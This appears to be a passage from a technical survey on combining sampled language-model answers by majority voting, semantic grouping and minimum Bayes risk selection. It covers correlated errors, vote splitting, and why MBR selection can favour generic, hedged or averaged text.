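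In the third version of the paper, Bahuguna also drops a claim about choosing the number of votes. The second version had reported that a method based on Chen and colleagues' analysis could estimate the best number from four or eight samples per question better than a simple baseline. When Bahuguna reran the comparison with 20 random seeds, the result held for 8 seeds with four samples and 14 with eight, fewer than the 16 Bahuguna had set as the standard.

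### Long documents

Samples can also share an error because of where information appears in the prompt. Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, on seven long-input datasets. Using eight samples instead of one greedy output significantly improved results in only three of the 56 combinations of model and dataset.

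In most of these tests, which involved summaries and free-text answers, GPT-4o read the eight outputs and picked the best. Only QuALITY, a set of 2,086 multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, used majority voting. No model improved significantly on it. Llama-3.1-8B got worse by between 4.3 and 7.8 points, while most of the others changed very little. Temperature could explain some of the loss, because the voting samples were generated at 1.0 and the comparison output used greedy decoding.

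In the more useful experiment for understanding votes, Byerly and Khashabi examined the samples before combining them. They gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 documents, and placed the only document containing the answer at the beginning, middle or end. When the task was to answer the question from 30 documents, Qwen2.5-7B was about 15 points less accurate with that document in the middle than at either end. When the task was to name the right document and it came last of 30, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases. In one example, seven of the eight samples relied on the first document although the answer was in the last.

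Byerly and Khashabi say this breaks the assumption that errors are independent, although even independent samples will repeat a mistake if the document's position makes that mistake the likely answer. Going from 8 samples to 16 improved question answering by less than one point and made document retrieval worse.

Shuffling the documents before each sample should reduce the influence of mistakes that depend on one order, but Byerly and Khashabi did not test this. They suggest other remedies, such as retrieving a few relevant passages first so that the model reads a shorter prompt.

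### How far errors scatter on different tasks

Althoubi tested the same model on every type of question, so the types can be compared directly. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with reasoning off and on. AIME and AMC are maths competitions, and MMLU-Pro is a ten-option multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The third column is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match, and the last is the share of questions on which at most three of eight samples were correct.

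| Benchmark | Answer format | Wrong answers match (off / on) | Mostly wrong (off / on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Open | 14% / 26% | 80% / 17% |
| AMC | Open | 22% / 25% | 31% / 6% |
| MATH-500 | Open | 38% / 51% | 11% / 3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 options | 60% / 75% | 21% / 15% |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 65% / 77% | 47% / 34% |

Wrong answers to open maths questions scatter much more than wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice questions have fewer possible answers, but that explains only some of the difference. If errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, two wrong answers to the same question would match 33% of the time on GPQA Diamond, which has three wrong options, and 11% of the time on MMLU-Pro, which has nine. The actual rates were far higher, and nearly the same on both tests. Adding more wrong options evidently does little if the model keeps choosing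 the same one. Bahuguna notes that GPQA's wrong options were deliberately made plausible, which would encourage this repetition.

Even when errors are scattered, the correct answer must appear often enough to win the vote. With reasoning off, Qwen3-8B's errors on AIME were the most scattered in the table, but most of its answers were wrong on 80% of the questions, and an answer that appears once in eight samples will seldom win. Over all the benchmarks, when between one and three of eight samples were correct, the vote returned the correct answer 14.4% of the time for models without reasoning and 9.8% for models with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are well below the rate of over a third in the MATH-500 log, although that log had 256 samples per problem and no multiple-choice questions.

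Voting changed the outcome from right to wrong on at most 0.2% of the questions that a model mostly got right. Voting over eight samples raised the reasoning models' accuracy by 9.2 points on AIME and 5.3 on GPQA Diamond, and the other models' by 4.7 and 3.5.

Voting therefore tends to work well on questions with short, open answers that the model gets right fairly often. It tends to work less well on multiple-choice questions with a tempting wrong option, and on long documents in which the relevant passage is easy to miss. The rates for particular benchmarks are rough. For example, the 51% in the table for MATH-500 with reasoning on is based on only 25 problems, because the others produced too few errors.

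### What is known about newer models

Most of these measurements come from small or old models, so they don't show how large the gap is for today's strongest systems. Those systems would answer nearly all of the GSM8K and MATH-500 problems correctly on the first try, so a gap is more likely to appear on harder questions.

Bahuguna tried to repeat the GPQA experiment on three reasoning models but could not do so on a total budget of less than five dollars. The hosting service did not offer one of the models. MiniMax-M2.7 reached an answer in only 65% of samples, even with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and Qwen3.5-9B never reached one with limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Scoring only the finished samples would have over-represented questions with short solutions.

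Althoubi comes closer, and offers the last column of the table as a partial replication, in which the model is wrong most of the time on 47% of GPQA questions with reasoning off and 34% with it on. But voting doesn't necessarily backfire on these questions. It can't lower accuracy on a question the model never gets right, and it can still raise accuracy on one the model gets right 40% of the time if the wrong answers are spread across many options. The drop suggests that backfire is less common with reasoning on, but doesn't show by how much.

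Some indirect evidence comes from larger models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used a panel of other models to choose among samples from DeepSeek-V3.2. The panel beat self-consistency by 20.0 points on AIME 2024, 6.6 on GPQA and 3.3 on MMLU-Pro, and tied with it on maths tests that DeepSeek-V3.2 had nearly mastered. Since the panel could only choose from the model's own samples, the correct answer must have been present but outvoted on at least that share of the questions. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so 20 points is six questions.

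In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions. They compared each model's answer to the original question with its answers to three altered versions, for instance with the options reordered or the wording changed, rather than simply resampling. The models were wrong in about 9% of cases, and 60% of those errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 out of 1. In nearly half of all the errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version, so a vote over the versions could not have fixed them.

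Their results also complicate the advice about open answers. On FinQA, where the model has to calculate a number from a financial table, 83% of the errors were highly consistent, compared with between 48% and 60% on the three multiple-choice datasets. One possible reason is that misreading a table leads to the same wrong number each time. Mistakes in the answer key could also produce this pattern, because a model that consistently gave the right answer would be marked wrong.

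### Measuring the gap on a new task

A small set of questions with known answers is enough to estimate the gap for a particular model and task. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) does this for the problem of working out which person, place or thing a name refers to. It draws ten samples for each name and calculates what would happen, on average, with fewer. If c of the n samples are correct, the chance that a random set of k includes at least one correct answer is

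$$\text{coverage at } k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For majority voting, the method averages over all possible sets of k samples, as Gui and colleagues' algorithm does, and gives partial credit when the correct answer ties for first place.

Suppose four of ten samples are correct, five give one wrong answer and one gives another. With one sample, coverage (the chance that at least one sample is correct) and voting accuracy are both 40%. With three, coverage is 83% and voting accuracy is 39%. With all ten, coverage is 100% and the vote is always wrong. Averaging these figures over all the questions shows whether extra votes are worthwhile. If voting accuracy stays flat while coverage climbs, a way of checking answers would be a better use of resources.

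## Grouping differently worded answers before counting

A model's most common answer can lose a majority vote if the software counts different wordings of that answer separately. Suppose someone asks a model ten times which North American country has the most people. Two samples give "USA", two give "United States", two give "United States of America" and four give "Mexico". Exact matching returns Mexico, which has four votes to two for each wording of the United States. Grouping the answers by meaning returns the United States by six votes to four.

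This is vote splitting, and it can affect any question whose answer has more than one natural wording. Several methods reduce it, some needing more computation than others, but they can also merge answers that should be counted separately.

### Vote splitting in elections and language models

Elections have the same problem. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, recalls running for class treasurer at age 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, as a third candidate, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. Charlotte was a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner.

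Tideman defines a set of candidates as clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or tied with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set or, if the winner is an outsider, which outsider wins. Plurality voting fails this test. If Michelle's and Charlotte's supporters had all ranked the other girl second, removing Charlotte would have given Michelle 23 votes to Tideman's 13.

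Some election rules pass this test. The alternative vote repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers each of those votes to the voter's next choice, so votes for one clone move to another. Sampled answers have no second choices to transfer, but software can compare what they mean and merge them. Unlike Michelle and Charlotte, who were two different people, answers that really are equivalent can be merged without losing anything, because any of the wordings will do.

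Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe a related problem in multiple-choice tests, where the model's answer is the listed option to which it gives the highest probability. One question asks what to use to submerge oneself in water, and the only sensible option is "Whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not an option, and so give "Whirlpool bath" less than "Puddle". Holtzman and colleagues point out that ignoring this competition between wordings favours answers with fewer paraphrases.

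Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in such as "the answer is:". This stops rare wordings from losing just because they are rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier ARC science questions. Voting over free-text samples has the advantage that other wordings of an answer appear among the samples, so the software can count them together.

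### Normalising strings and numbers

The simplest method is to rewrite every answer in a standard form before counting. A typical script extracts the final answer, converts it to lower case, removes punctuation and words such as "the", and puts numbers and dates into one format. "$1,200.00" and "1200 dollars" then match. A list of known aliases would fix the "USA" example.

The equivalent for computer programs is to run them and group those that produce the same output. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* on ARCADE, a set of Python tasks from data science notebooks. Using GPT-3.5, they got 26.0% of the tasks right with greedy decoding, 29.8% by voting over outputs that matched exactly, and 30.3% when hand-written rules also accepted near matches. The looser matching therefore added only 0.5 percentage points to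 the 3.8 gained by exact-match voting.

Normalising usually fails by leaving paraphrases in separate groups. *Anchor and Check* (2026) notes that normalised exact matching treats paraphrased answers as different on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of factual questions. A poorly written script can also group different answers together, for example by removing the units from "5 km" and "5 miles".

### Checking whether two answers imply each other

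To group paraphrases, software needs some test of meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, use entailment, the relation between two texts when the second follows from the first. They treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. The procedure is:

1. Attach the question to every answer, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can count as equivalent.
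2. Put the first answer in a group of its own.
3. Compare the next answer with the first member of each existing group, in both directions, using a small model trained to recognise entailment.
4. Add the answer to a group if both directions hold. If it matches no group, start a new one.
5. Repeat until every answer has a group.

Grouping ten samples takes at most 45 comparisons, each in two directions. It usually takes fewer because the procedure checks only one member of each group. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 examples by hand from each of two datasets. The method's judgements were right for 92.7% of the examples from TriviaQA and about 95% of those from CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages.

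They developed the method to measure a model's uncertainty rather than to choose an answer. Their measure, semantic entropy, is

$$SE = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where p(c) is the probability of each meaning c. It is zero if every answer has the same meaning and rises as the probability spreads over more meanings. A discrete version uses the share of samples in each group as p(c), so it needs no access to the model's probabilities. For the ten answers about North America, using natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.33 if each wording counts separately and 0.67 after grouping. The same groups can be used for a majority vote.

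Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used GPT-3.5 to judge whether answers entailed each other. They tested how well entropy identifies wrong answers, using the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 0.5 by chance. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, this probability was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy that ignored meaning. The result shows that grouping answers by meaning helps identify wrong ones, but it doesn't measure how often a vote over the groups is right, and semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model repeats consistently.

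Two-way entailment can be too strict about detail. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year, but the year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put them in separate groups, which would compete with each other in a vote.

The method also needs sensible answers to compare. Kuhn and colleagues found that at a temperature of 1.5, many answers were meaningless combinations of words from the passage, and accuracy fell to 61% in 100 judgements they checked by hand.

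Even perfect grouping covers only the meanings that happen to appear in the samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that the discrete version of semantic entropy tends to be too low with ten samples, partly because rare meanings are missing. One estimate of the total number of meanings, adapted from ecologists' methods for counting unseen species, is

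$$\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

for n samples in k groups, f₁ of which contain only one sample. If ten samples form five groups and three of those have one member, the estimate is about seven meanings. But if two of the three single answers are really paraphrases from a larger group, the correct estimate is 3.3. A few missed paraphrases can therefore make a model look much less certain than it is.

### Comparing embeddings

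An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses embeddings instead of entailment judgements. It attaches the question to each answer before embedding it, because a one-word answer provides little context on its own.

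Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, get the embeddings from the same model that wrote the answers. They add six special "summary tokens" to the end of each response and average the model's internal representations of those tokens. They train the tokens beforehand on responses labelled by their final answers, so that responses with the same answer have similar embeddings and those with different answers don't.

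Latent Self-Consistency then scores each response by its similarity to the others, with extra weight on close matches, and returns the highest-scoring one. An optional step compares each response only with its nearest neighbours, which reduces the influence of outliers. The method doesn't need to group the responses, so it is close to MBR selection with embedding similarity as the utility. It adds at most 0.9% to the time needed to generate responses, but it requires training and access to the model's internals, which many commercial services don't provide.

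In tests with ten responses per question, the method chose a response from the largest group 97.8% of the time on short-answer tasks and 92.4% on longer ones. Oh and Lee used GPT-4.1 to identify the most common response on the longer tasks and exact matching on the short ones, so the 97.8% doesn't show that the method fixes vote splitting. If it had correctly merged three wordings of one answer and chosen that answer over the exact-match winner, the choice would have counted as a mistake.

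The typical error with embeddings is to treat answers as equivalent because they are about the same topic. Two solutions to one maths problem may share nearly every word and differ only in the final number. This may be why a general-purpose sentence encoder did worse than Oh and Lee's summary tokens. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.9% with the general-purpose encoder and 52.6% with the summary tokens. When the encoder was trained in the same way as the tokens, the model scored 50.4%.

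### Asking a model to choose

The most flexible method is to put all the responses into one prompt and ask a model which one is most consistent with the rest. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues call this Universal Self-Consistency. It needs no parser, and it can handle answers that agree only in part. In one of their examples, every response is a different list of names, and the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

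With eight responses from Google's PaLM 2-L, the method scored 90.2% on GSM8K and 37.4% on MATH, against 90.4% and 37.9% for ordinary voting. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with misconceptions, and its free-text answers made ordinary voting impossible. An automatic judge rated 67.7% of the answers the method selected as truthful, compared with 62.9% of randomly chosen ones.

The model can miscount because it reads the responses instead of tallying them. On GSM8K, accuracy fell when the number of responses rose from eight to 16. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt and the model's imperfect counting. The order of the responses made little difference in their tests.

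The task is harder for weaker models. The table shows Oh and Lee's accuracy figures, in per cent, for three models on MATH and TriviaQA. They trained the summary tokens on data from both benchmarks, which may favour their method.

| Model | Benchmark | One sample | Exact voting | Latent Self-Consistency | Universal Self-Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 39.4 | 52.5 | 52.6 | 44.8 |
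| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 62.4 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH | 71.9 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 48.1 | 56.1 | 55.5 | 50.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MATH | 65.1 | 68.6 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | TriviaQA | 85.2 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.5 |

Exact voting does about as well as either alternative, and usually better than asking the model. Universal Self-Consistency also added between 7% and 18% to the running time. For short answers like these, there is little reason to use a method that takes more computation than careful normalising, unless inspecting the samples reveals that paraphrases are splitting the vote.

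A model that reads all the responses may also choose the one it rates as correct, even if most of the others disagree. Oh and Lee argue that this explains some of the method's gains. In their tests, the model chose a response from the largest group only 88.2% of the time on short-answer tasks and 79.6% on longer ones. This can be useful, but the selected answer then depends partly on the model's own assessment, so it is weaker evidence that most of the samples agreed.

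### Merging too much

A grouping rule that is too loose can merge answers that conflict. For example, a lenient judge might accept "1912" as equivalent to "about 1910", and "about 1910" as equivalent to "the early twentieth century", but reject "1912" and "the early twentieth century" because one is so much more precise. These judgments can't all reflect true equivalence, because if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A must mean the same as C.

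What happens next depends on how the software builds its groups. One common approach is to link every matching pair and treat everything connected by links as one group. All three answers then end up together, with "about 1910" as the bridge. With Kuhn and colleagues' procedure, which checks only the first member of each group, the result depends on which answer comes first:

| First answer | Resulting groups |
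|---|---|
| "about 1910" | All three together |
| "1912" | "1912" with "about 1910"; "the early twentieth century" alone |
| "the early twentieth century" | "the early twentieth century" with "about 1910"; "1912" alone |

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that groups can depend on the order of comparison, although they found that most cases in their data were clear-cut.

These groups can change a vote. Suppose three samples give "1912", two give "about 1910", one gives "the early twentieth century" and four give "1934". Exact matching returns 1934. If the first three answers chain together, their group wins by six votes to four. The software must then pick one wording from the group. If it picks the first or most central member, it could return "the early twentieth century", which only one sample gave. The reported agreement would be 60%, although no single year had more than 40% of the samples.

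Vague answers do even better if the software requires entailment in only one direction, so that a sample supports any answer it implies. Every sample that implies "1912" also implies "the early twentieth century", so the vague answer can never have less support than the specific one. Picking the answer with the most support will therefore tend to return the least informative one.

Some published methods have features that make chaining more likely. *VISTA* (2026), which measures disagreement among the outputs of models that process images and text, puts all outputs connected by links into one group. Its prompt for judging entailment includes the instruction "Ignore differences in wording or detail level", which would encourage a judge to match a specific answer with a vague one. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), a study of the range of claims that models produce, a claim joins a group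 if it matches at least one member. An extra step then breaks up the larger groups.

Chaining can also happen when no answer is vague, because judges make random mistakes. If two groups of five answers have different meanings, there are 25 pairs with one answer from each group, and wrongly matching a single pair is enough to connect the groups. A judge that wrongly matches 2% of such pairs has about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake, assuming its errors are independent.

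For this reason, *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) treats each judgement as a noisy link between two answers. It assumes that links appear with one probability between equivalent answers and another between different ones. It then uses spectral clustering to find groups of answers with many links among them, so a single mistaken link between two dense groups has little effect.

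### When better grouping helps the wrong answer

Vote splitting also affects wrong answers, which can help the correct answer win. Suppose four samples correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, and six name Sydney, two each as "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and "Sydney, New South Wales". Exact matching returns Canberra by four votes to two. Grouping the answers by meaning returns Sydney by six to four.

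Grouping therefore brings the vote closer to the model's most common meaning, whether or not that meaning is correct. It is most likely to help when correct answers have many wordings and wrong ones have few, or when the wrong answers differ in meaning. Exact matching makes errors look more scattered than they are, so a test of whether a model's wrong answers disagree should also group them by meaning first.

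The number of different meanings among sampled answers can vary a lot between tasks. Kuhn and colleagues drew ten answers per question from OPT-30B, an older open model. On TriviaQA, the answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings when the model got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. On CoQA, the averages were 1.8 and 1.3. When the model was wrong, its answers to the trivia questions often differed in substance, while its answers on CoQA mostly repeated one or two meanings in different words.

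This makes accuracy alone a poor test of a grouping method. If accuracy falls after grouping, the method may be making mistakes, or it may be correctly counting the votes for a popular wrong answer. To tell which, someone has to check the groups against human judgements.

### Testing whether the grouping decides the winner

Sometimes regrouping answers can't change which one wins. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that surface form competition can't change a multiple-choice prediction if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Similarly, if one exact string has more than half the votes, merging can't make it lose, because all the other answers together have fewer.

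If no string makes up more than half of the stored answers, they can be regrouped under a stricter rule and a looser one. The strict rule might be normalised exact matching or entailment in both directions. The loose one might ignore differences in precision or accept a lower embedding similarity. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for questions about images, has a similarity threshold that controls how coarse its groups are, so raising and lowering it would produce both groupings.

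If the same answer wins under each grouping rule, the choice of rule probably isn't deciding the result, although the answer may still be wrong. *Anchor and Check* ran a similar test after finding that, for three models, semantic entropy did no better with ten samples than with five. Unmerged paraphrases were a possible reason, but the pattern was the same when the paper repeated the analysis with entailment grouping, which ruled that explanation out.

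If the winner changes, someone should read the answers that moved between groups and decide what level of detail the question requires. "1998" and "1 October 1998" can share a group if the user wants the year of BSkyB's launch, but not if the user needs the exact date. When a group mixes levels of detail, the software should return its most common specific answer and report both how many samples gave that answer and how many are in the whole group.

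## Why minimum Bayes risk selection prefers generic and hedged text

Grouping by meaning suits short answers, because two short answers either match or don't. A paragraph makes many claims, so two samples may share some of them and differ on the rest. MBR selection can handle this with a graded utility, which gives partial credit for similarity.

When the utility gives partial credit, the winner is the medoid, the sample closest on average to all the others, even if it is the only one of its kind. Depending on the samples and the utility, the medoid can be generic (it leaves out details), hedged (it half-states several positions) or averaged (a compromise between incompatible answers).

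### How details drop out

Suppose someone asks a model for a sentence about an architect and draws four samples. All four mention that she designed the city library. One adds that she trained in Vienna, another that she won a prize in 1962, and a third that she taught drawing, while the fourth adds nothing.

Suppose the utility is F1 over claims, which is twice the number of claims two texts share, divided by the sum of their claim counts. Any two of the longer texts have two claims each and share one, so their F1 is 2/4, or 0.5. A longer text also shares one claim with the bare text, which has only that claim, so their F1 is 2/3. The table compares each text with the other three.

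| Candidate | Vienna | Prize | Teaching | Library only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library and Vienna | – | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Library and prize | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Library and teaching | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.667 | 0.556 |
| Library only | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | – | 0.667 |

Minimum Bayes risk selection picks the text without details, although three of the four samples include one. Each detail appears in only one sample, so it lowers that sample's score. The result would be the same whether the details were all true or all invented.

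Minimum Bayes risk selection can favor a text with no details over one with a fairly common detail. Suppose 99 of 100 samples state the shared claim and one detail, and the remaining sample states only the shared claim. This bare text scores 0.667 against each of the others. A text whose detail appears in a proportion p of the other samples scores 1 against those and 0.5 against nearly all the rest, for an average of about 0.5 + 0.5p. This exceeds 0.667 only if p is above one third. A text whose detail appears in 40% of the samples would therefore score higher than the bare text, but one whose detail appears in 30% would score lower, even though the model wrote the bare text only once in a hundred attempts.

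F1 combines precision, the share of the candidate's claims that the other text also makes, with recall, the share of the other text's claims that the candidate covers. The bare text about the architect would win by more if the utility were precision alone, with an average of 1 against 0.5, but would lose on recall alone, with 0.5 against 0.667 for each of the longer texts. Extra claims never lower recall, so using recall alone favours long texts even when the additions are false.

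This also requires at least one sample without such a detail. MBR selection can't delete a detail from a candidate, so if every sample about the architect had included one, the winner would have too.

### Compromises between clusters

Samples can also disagree about the main point. Suppose a model is asked which floor a meeting is on, and its seven sampled answers are 0, 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 and 10, where 0 is the ground floor. The next table scores each answer against all seven samples, including itself. Lower squared error is better, as is a higher share of exact matches.

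| Candidate | Times sampled | Average squared error | Share of exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 46.4 | 3/7 |
| 5 | 1 | 21.4 | 1/7 |
| 10 | 3 | 46.4 | 3/7 |

Squared error selects the fifth floor, which only one sample gave. Exact match selects either the ground floor or the tenth, which tie. If the meeting is on one of those two floors, the fifth floor is the only one of these three answers that is certain to be wrong.

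The two groups can differ in size. With four samples at 0, one at 5 and two at 10, squared error still selects 5, even though most samples give 0. It switches to 0 only when five samples give 0, one gives 5 and one gives 10. There must also be a sample in the middle, because without the 5 the method would have to choose floor 0 or floor 10.

*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) illustrates the same effect with a distribution that has two peaks. Under squared error, the best point is the mean, which lies between the peaks, where there are hardly any samples. When the method has to choose from actual samples, it usually picks one on the edge of a peak. By contrast, a utility that is high for close neighbours and almost zero beyond them selects the top of the larger peak.

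The difference comes from how the utility treats distant samples. If they add almost nothing to a candidate's average score, the score depends on how many samples are close to the candidate. Bertsch and colleagues note that this is the same calculation as kernel density estimation, which estimates how crowded each part of a distribution is. But squared error keeps rising with distance, so samples on the far side of a gap have the most influence, and the method favors candidates that are not too far from either group.

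A common way to compare texts has the same weakness as squared error. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two texts is 2 − 2cos, where cos is their cosine similarity. Maximising average cosine similarity is therefore the same as minimising average squared distance. The average can also be written as

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r \in R}\cos(y,r) = e_y \cdot \bar{e}$$

where e with subscript y is the candidate's embedding and ē is the average of the N sample embeddings. The samples affect the result only through that one average, so the method can't distinguish two tight clusters from one loose group with the same average.

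This explains why scores fell with distance from the centre in the experiment by Jinnai and colleagues described earlier, which used cosine similarity. They saw the same pattern in a second set of assistant dialogues and in German–English translation. However, closeness to the centre is not in itself a measure of vagueness.

A compromise between two texts is harder to define than the midpoint between two numbers. Eikema and colleagues give an example in which a customer has an unreliable router. The prompt tells the model to reply with either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. Standard MBR selection chose a response with three short steps and a one-line complaint to send to the shop. This response resembled both kinds of answer but broke the instruction to give only one.

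A majority vote over final answers avoids this problem, unless the compromise is itself the most common answer.

### Hedging between positions

A hedged answer mentions several positions without committing to any. "Either 1912 or 1934" is hedged, while "1923" averages the two dates. Hedging is sometimes the right response, and Eikema and colleagues accept that offering a choice between clusters, as in "either A or B", may be appropriate.

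Suppose seven samples explain why a company failed. Three blame its debts, three blame a new competitor, and one suggests that either could have been responsible. If similarity is measured by F1 over the causes mentioned, the hedged answer scores 2/3 against each of the others. An answer that blames only the debts scores 1 against the two that agree with it, 0 against the three that blame the competitor and 2/3 against the hedge, for an average of 0.444. Minimum Bayes risk selection therefore returns the hedged answer, although six of the seven samples blame a single cause.

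In a larger set with a few hedged samples, one of them would win until about two thirds of all the samples blamed the same cause. A smaller but still clear majority for one explanation could therefore lose to an answer that names both. Exact match over the causes would return the majority explanation.

The table lists the conditions for each outcome. Real samples can meet more than one of them at once.

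| Outcome | How the samples differ | Utility that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic text | They agree on the main claim but add different details, and at least one adds few or none | Precision, or a balance of precision and recall |
| Hedged text | They take different positions, and at least one mentions several | Overlap with partial credit for each position |
| Averaged text | They form separate clusters, with at least one sample in between | Closeness that keeps falling with distance, such as negative squared error or cosine similarity |

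Researchers have tested parts of this account by measuring the selected texts' length, use of common words and quality. They did not count hedges in any of the experiments described below, so a preference for hedged text remains a prediction from the arithmetic. A direct test would count the specific claims and uncommitted answers in each selected text and in a random sample from the same set.

### Length and word choice

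The most detailed measurements come from translation. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) compared MBR selection with beam search and single samples, using several utilities. One was chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters two texts share. The number after its name sets the balance between precision and recall, with chrF-0.5 favoring precision and chrF-2 favoring recall. The table shows the average number of tokens per translation.

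| Method | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| Single sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, length-normalised | 11.61 | 14.45 | 8.23 | 19.62 |
| MBR, chrF-0.5 | 10.63 | 12.99 | 8.08 | 18.02 |
| MBR, chrF-2 | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |
| MBR, symmetric chrF-2 | 11.48 | 14.16 | 8.18 | 19.40 |

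The selected translations were 3% to 14% shorter than single samples with chrF-0.5 and up to 7% longer with chrF-2. This matches the architect example, where precision favoured the bare text and recall favoured the longer texts.

The last row shows the results for a balanced utility. Müller and Sennrich scored each pair of translations in both directions and took the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is also how F1 combines precision and recall. They expected this to remove the length bias, but the selected translations were still 1% to 7% shorter than single samples. Symmetric versions of two other utilities gave similar results. A short translation can still contain everything in the original sentence, so these figures are only indirect evidence that details were lost.

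MBR selection also overused common tokens and underused rare ones. The bias was weaker than with beam search, but single samples matched the true frequencies better than either. Müller and Sennrich suggest that a rare word adds little to a utility based on matching text because it seldom appears in the other samples. But single samples produced the worst translations overall.

Errors in names and numbers are a different problem, because some utilities barely penalize them. Bertsch and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amrhein and Sennrich in which MBR selection with COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, led to more errors in both. If a utility gives a pair of translations almost the same score whether or not their dates match, agreement about the date has little effect on which translation is selected.

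Bertsch and colleagues found little sign of shortening in their own experiments. They selected summaries of news articles using ROUGE-1, which measures how many words two texts share. The selected summaries were 112% as long as the human ones, compared with 114% for beam search with its usual length correction and 108% without it. For Romanian–English translation, with the word-overlap score BLEU as the utility, the selected texts were almost exactly as long as the references. Müller and Sennrich had found that selecting with BLEU shortened translations, so the effect seems to depend on the model, the sampling method and the utility.

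*Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023) reports a lower figure for summaries selected with BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings of their tokens. They averaged 87% of the length of the human summaries. This comparison can't show how much of the difference came from selection, since the model's ordinary samples might have been just as short.

Central summaries can still be good. In Bertsch and colleagues' main comparison, MBR selection raised the ROUGE-1 score against human summaries from 44.0 with greedy decoding to 46.9. This comparison favours MBR because ROUGE-1 was also the utility, but the score still reached 46.0 when the utility was BERTScore. Any details the selected summaries left out did not reduce their overlap with the human summaries enough to cancel the gain.

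### Dialogue and instruction following

Translations of the same sentence should all mean the same thing, but replies in a conversation can have different purposes. To test how this affects MBR selection, Eikema and colleagues built 3,000 artificial sets of samples with the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model. For each conversation, they asked the model to write responses with four purposes, such as asking a question or making a commitment, or with six emotions. For each instruction, they asked for responses in four layouts, including a list and a table. Each set contained 25 responses of each kind.

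They then checked whether MBR would have selected the same response if it had compared only the responses in that response's own group. It would have done so in 36.3% of cases with BERTScore and 48.3% with BLEURT, another learned measure of similarity. A random choice would match 4% of the time, so the method retained some information about each group. In most sets, though, the responses from other groups changed which response MBR selected.

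The artificial sets give every kind of response equal weight, but a real model may strongly favour one. In one of the printed examples, people are discussing relatives who arrived without warning, and the selected reply is "really frustrated" while the best one in the angry group is "furious". In another, the selected reply to a man who plans to leave his girlfriend ends with general advice to communicate openly, which the best reply in the sad group does not include. A response can also fail this test without being vague. When the task was to find the prime factors of 22, the selected answer was the longer one, which added that 22 is not prime.

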